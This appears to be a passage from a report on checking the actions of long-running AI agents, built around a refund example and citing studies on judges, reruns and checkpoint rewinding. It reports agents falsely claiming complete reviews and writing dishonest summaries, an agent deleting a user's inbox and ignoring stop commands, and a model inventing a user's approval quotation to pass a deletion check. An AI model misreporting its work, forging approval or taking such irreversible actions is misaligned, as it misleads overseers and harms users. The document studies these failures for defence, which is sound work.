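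Step 80 can therefore look correct even after a mistake at step 30. In 84.1 percent of the failed runs in those two fields, the last step was labeled correct. Each label is based on what the agent knew at the time, so a refund that follows sensibly from a bad summary could be labeled correct.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The agent's explanation for the $240 refund would be coherent even if the refund were wrong, because both come from the same prefix. The explanation is that the policy allows the refund and the balance is $240. If the summary at step 30 is wrong, the explanation and the refund will both be wrong in the same way, so they will still agree.

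An agent's convincing explanation is weak evidence that its action was right. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of an agent's refunds are wrong, and that it gives a convincing explanation for 98 percent of the right ones and 95 percent of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then lowers the chance of an error only from 10 percent to 9.7 percent. If a new lookup of the balance agrees with 99 percent of the right refunds and 5 percent of the wrong ones, its agreement lowers the chance of an error from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent.

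Asking the agent whether it is sure has the same weakness. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing had visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The agent's explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check, and if it is incoherent, that is a good reason to stop.

### What each check can catch

The table shows how four checks would do on the refund.

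| Check | Out-of-date balance | Wrong summary | Lost instruction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match each claim to a tool result | No | Yes | No | A search of the log |
| Read the sources again before acting | Yes | Yes | Only if the instructions are among them | A few tool calls |
| Give a fresh model the raw evidence | Only if the evidence is current | Yes | Only if it gets the original instructions | Another model run |
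| Change the evidence and rerun | No | Indirectly | Only if the tester restores the rule | Several reruns and a simulated refund tool |

### Matching each claim to a tool result

A program can check whether each figure in the agent's explanation appears in the tool results. It has to match the customer and the type of figure as well as the number, since a "240" found there might be the price of a lamp.

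*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that recording the source of each stored fact would have addressed the error in 38 percent of its 95 failed runs. It was the most direct remedy in 20 of them, more than any other remedy, mostly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected fabricated facts. These judgments come from reading the trajectories, and nobody reran the agents with the rule in place.

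The agent may also make claims about its own work, such as "I reviewed all of this customer's earlier refunds." *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims by asking twelve models to review collections of files, then using the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it can start).

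Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in its final report, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. In runs with a false claim, agents missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 percent in runs where they opened every file. Requiring the agents to use subagents led them to open more files, but between 83 and 100 percent of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

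The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

A low rate of false claims in one kind of report is little evidence that a model's other reports are accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model falsely claims to have finished a task less often than earlier models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog's account of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives a rate of dishonest summaries of coding work of 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' test, which measured a different kind of report, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

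None of these sources reports how the rate changes with the length of a run. In the closest result, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. But this doesn't measure length, because an agent can read very little in a long run. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of tasks with very long trajectories, where the question matters most.

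### Reading the source again

Of the four checks, looking up the balance just before the refund gives the most benefit for the least effort, because one tool call catches both the outdated balance and the wrong summary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that checking beliefs against the environment would have addressed 43 percent of the failures it studied.

The agent should also reason afresh after the lookup, because it can have the right number in its context and still not use it, as happened in those failed runs. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock test, an accurate table of the locks reduced violations much less than new reasoning did. A safer design has the software look up the balance itself and block the refund if the amounts differ, so the model doesn't have to make the comparison.

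A new lookup can still go wrong. If the agent has the wrong customer, it will get an accurate balance for the wrong account. The balance can also change between the lookup and the payment. The payment system can prevent this by checking the balance and sending the money in a single operation, a technique common in databases.

Checking every source before every step would be slow, so it makes sense to reserve these checks for actions that can't be undone. A refund is easy to identify because the software can detect when the agent calls the refund tool. Irreversible actions are harder to identify when an agent has general access to a computer. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, of which 75 percent were irreversible, and a search for suspicious keywords missed 77 percent of them.

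### Giving a fresh model the raw evidence

Another option is to have a new instance of a model judge the proposed refund using the policy, the account record and the manager's instructions, but none of the first agent's reasoning, so that the wrong summary can't mislead it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that an independent judge would have addressed 74 percent of the failures it studied, more than any other remedy.

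In tests, judges do much worse when they have to read a whole run. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete runs, including the agents' reasoning. The best judge found the exact first mistake in 26.8 percent of failed software runs and 32.3 percent of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps of that mistake raised the best scores to 48.7 and 54.2 percent.

The judges were hardly better at deciding whether a run had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the failed software runs but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 55 percent of the clean ones. In computer use, it caught 98 percent of the failures and flagged about 80 percent of the clean runs. The study scores the judges by F1, which combines the share of failures they catch with the share of flagged runs that did fail. On software runs, the best judge scored 69.9, while a judge that called every run a failure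 would have scored 67.5.

A fresh model may still judge the refund well, because it has a much narrower question to answer. Lin and colleagues' agents judged nearly all proposed actions correctly when they had the evidence in front of them. The fresh model should therefore see a small set of raw records rather than the agent's 80 steps of reasoning.

Someone still has to choose which records the fresh model sees. If the bundle contains only the account record from step 29, the fresh model will approve a refund that was right at step 29, even if it no longer is. A second copy of the same model may also misread a record the same way the first did. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, so it would be sensible to leave out who proposed the refund.

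A trained judge can do better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small, 4-billion-parameter model, on their labeled runs and used it to choose among several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. The method works for programming tasks, where the user can discard the other attempts, but not for actions like sending a refund, where every attempt takes effect.

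### Changing the evidence

Late in a run, an agent might propose a $240 refund when the account record shows a balance of $204. To test whether the amount depends on the record, a tester can copy the run, change the balance in the record to $150, and see what the agent does next. If it still proposes $240, the amount comes from its own summary, not from the record.

The refund may still be correct, because the summary may be accurate. The test identifies the text that determines the amount, and someone then has to check that text against the record.

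The result depends heavily on where the copy begins. In the file-lock test, swapping the history after the model had written its reasoning almost never changed the action, so starting just before the refund command will make almost any agent appear to ignore its tool results. The tester should start before the latest reasoning, and then again before the summary at step 30. If the amount changes only in the second test, the existing summary is preventing the record from affecting the refund.

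The same method can reveal a lost instruction. The tester puts the manager's rule back into the model's input at step 80 and sees whether the agent now asks for approval. This works only for a rule the tester already suspects is missing. Each test also needs several reruns to allow for random variation, so the method is better for testing an agent before deployment than for approving individual refunds.

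### Returning to a saved checkpoint

If a check shows that the summary was wrong, the agent has to either correct itself and carry on or return to step 29 and continue from there. If it carries on, everything it wrote between steps 30 and 80 stays in its context.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run. It saves the agent's context and workspace files at every step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

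The system was tested with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, each with several related requirements. The table shows how often the agent met every requirement with different parts of the system removed.

| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2 |
| Full system | 87.8 |
| Files not restored | 43.9 |
| Context not restored | 65.9 |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2 |

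Rewinding the agent without restoring the files was worse than not rewinding it. The agent's history then ends at an earlier point, but the files still contain the results of its later work. Pakhomov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they corrected an agent's history but left the error in the grid it was filling.

In one task, the agent repaired a software library, then accidentally overwrote six test files while making a catalog. If it carried on, the files stayed altered, and if it started over, it lost the repairs. Rewinding to just before it began the catalog kept the repairs and recovered the files. Rewinding had a small advantage over the other strategies on tasks that normally took few steps and a larger one on longer tasks.

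Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 failed runs with and without rewinding. The agent completed 30 percent with rewinding and 8 percent without.

These results come from a setting that suits the method. After each failed submission, the agent received a message identifying the requirement it had missed. A wrong refund produces no such message, because the payment system reports success either way. The method also can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it can't reverse a refund. Rewinding the agent after a refund would resemble the version that didn't restore the files, and the agent might send the refund again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites earlier work in which restored agents could repeat payments they had already made.

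By that study's assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Almost none of those runs changed anything outside the agent's own environment, so we can't tell from them how often a checkpoint would help with payments.

For the refund, the checkpoint and the check should therefore both come before the payment. Returning from step 80 to step 29 repeats up to 50 steps of work, but that is much easier than recovering money from the wrong person.

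### When compression removes an instruction

When compression drops the manager's rule, the failure isn't decay, because the rule is no longer in the model's input.

This may have happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, in February 2026. She had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to "Confirm before acting" (Fortune, 2026), but it began deleting her inbox. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the context. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

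That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the exact text the model received. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent also continued despite repeated commands to stop. Those commands were new, so the earlier loss of an instruction can't explain why they failed.

A test of a refund agent can't show what compression removes if the run is too short to trigger it, as with the test inbox. Software can prevent the loss of standing instructions by copying them word for word into the context after each compression. For a rule about money, it's safer to build the limit into the refund tool, so that any payment above $200 needs approval even if the instruction is missing from the context.

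Approval for an action must come from somewhere the agent can't write to. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case where a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. The model passed the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. Matching the quotation against the user's messages would have caught this. Such workarounds were rare, occurring in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

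### What a late step has in its favor

An agent handling a refund would have had only the policy at step 6, but by step 80 it may also have confirmed the order, found the original payment and ruled out an earlier refund. Lin and colleagues' agents often failed because they acted too soon.

Later steps can also benefit from feedback. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76 percent of cases, yet they solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests exposed errors and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19 percent of the time. Feedback plausibly explains much of the gap, though the tasks differ in other ways too. An agent can also check a late step against work saved in a file or database, rather than relying only on its memory.

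Rahman and colleagues argue that long runs fail mainly because agents don't catch and reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. Sinha and colleagues found rising error rates in some models, so this won't be true of every agent. Even for agents whose error rates rise, the step number is a poor guide to whether a particular refund is right. A refund at step 80 based on a balance the agent looked up at step 79 has better support than one at step 40 based on a summary from step 10.

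Actions taken late in a run are sometimes hazardous. Many of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' audit happened late in long runs, when the agent's context was filling up and it deleted files or freed other resources to keep going. Software can measure how full the context is and require approval for deletions once it passes a set threshold, whether that happens at step 20 or step 80.
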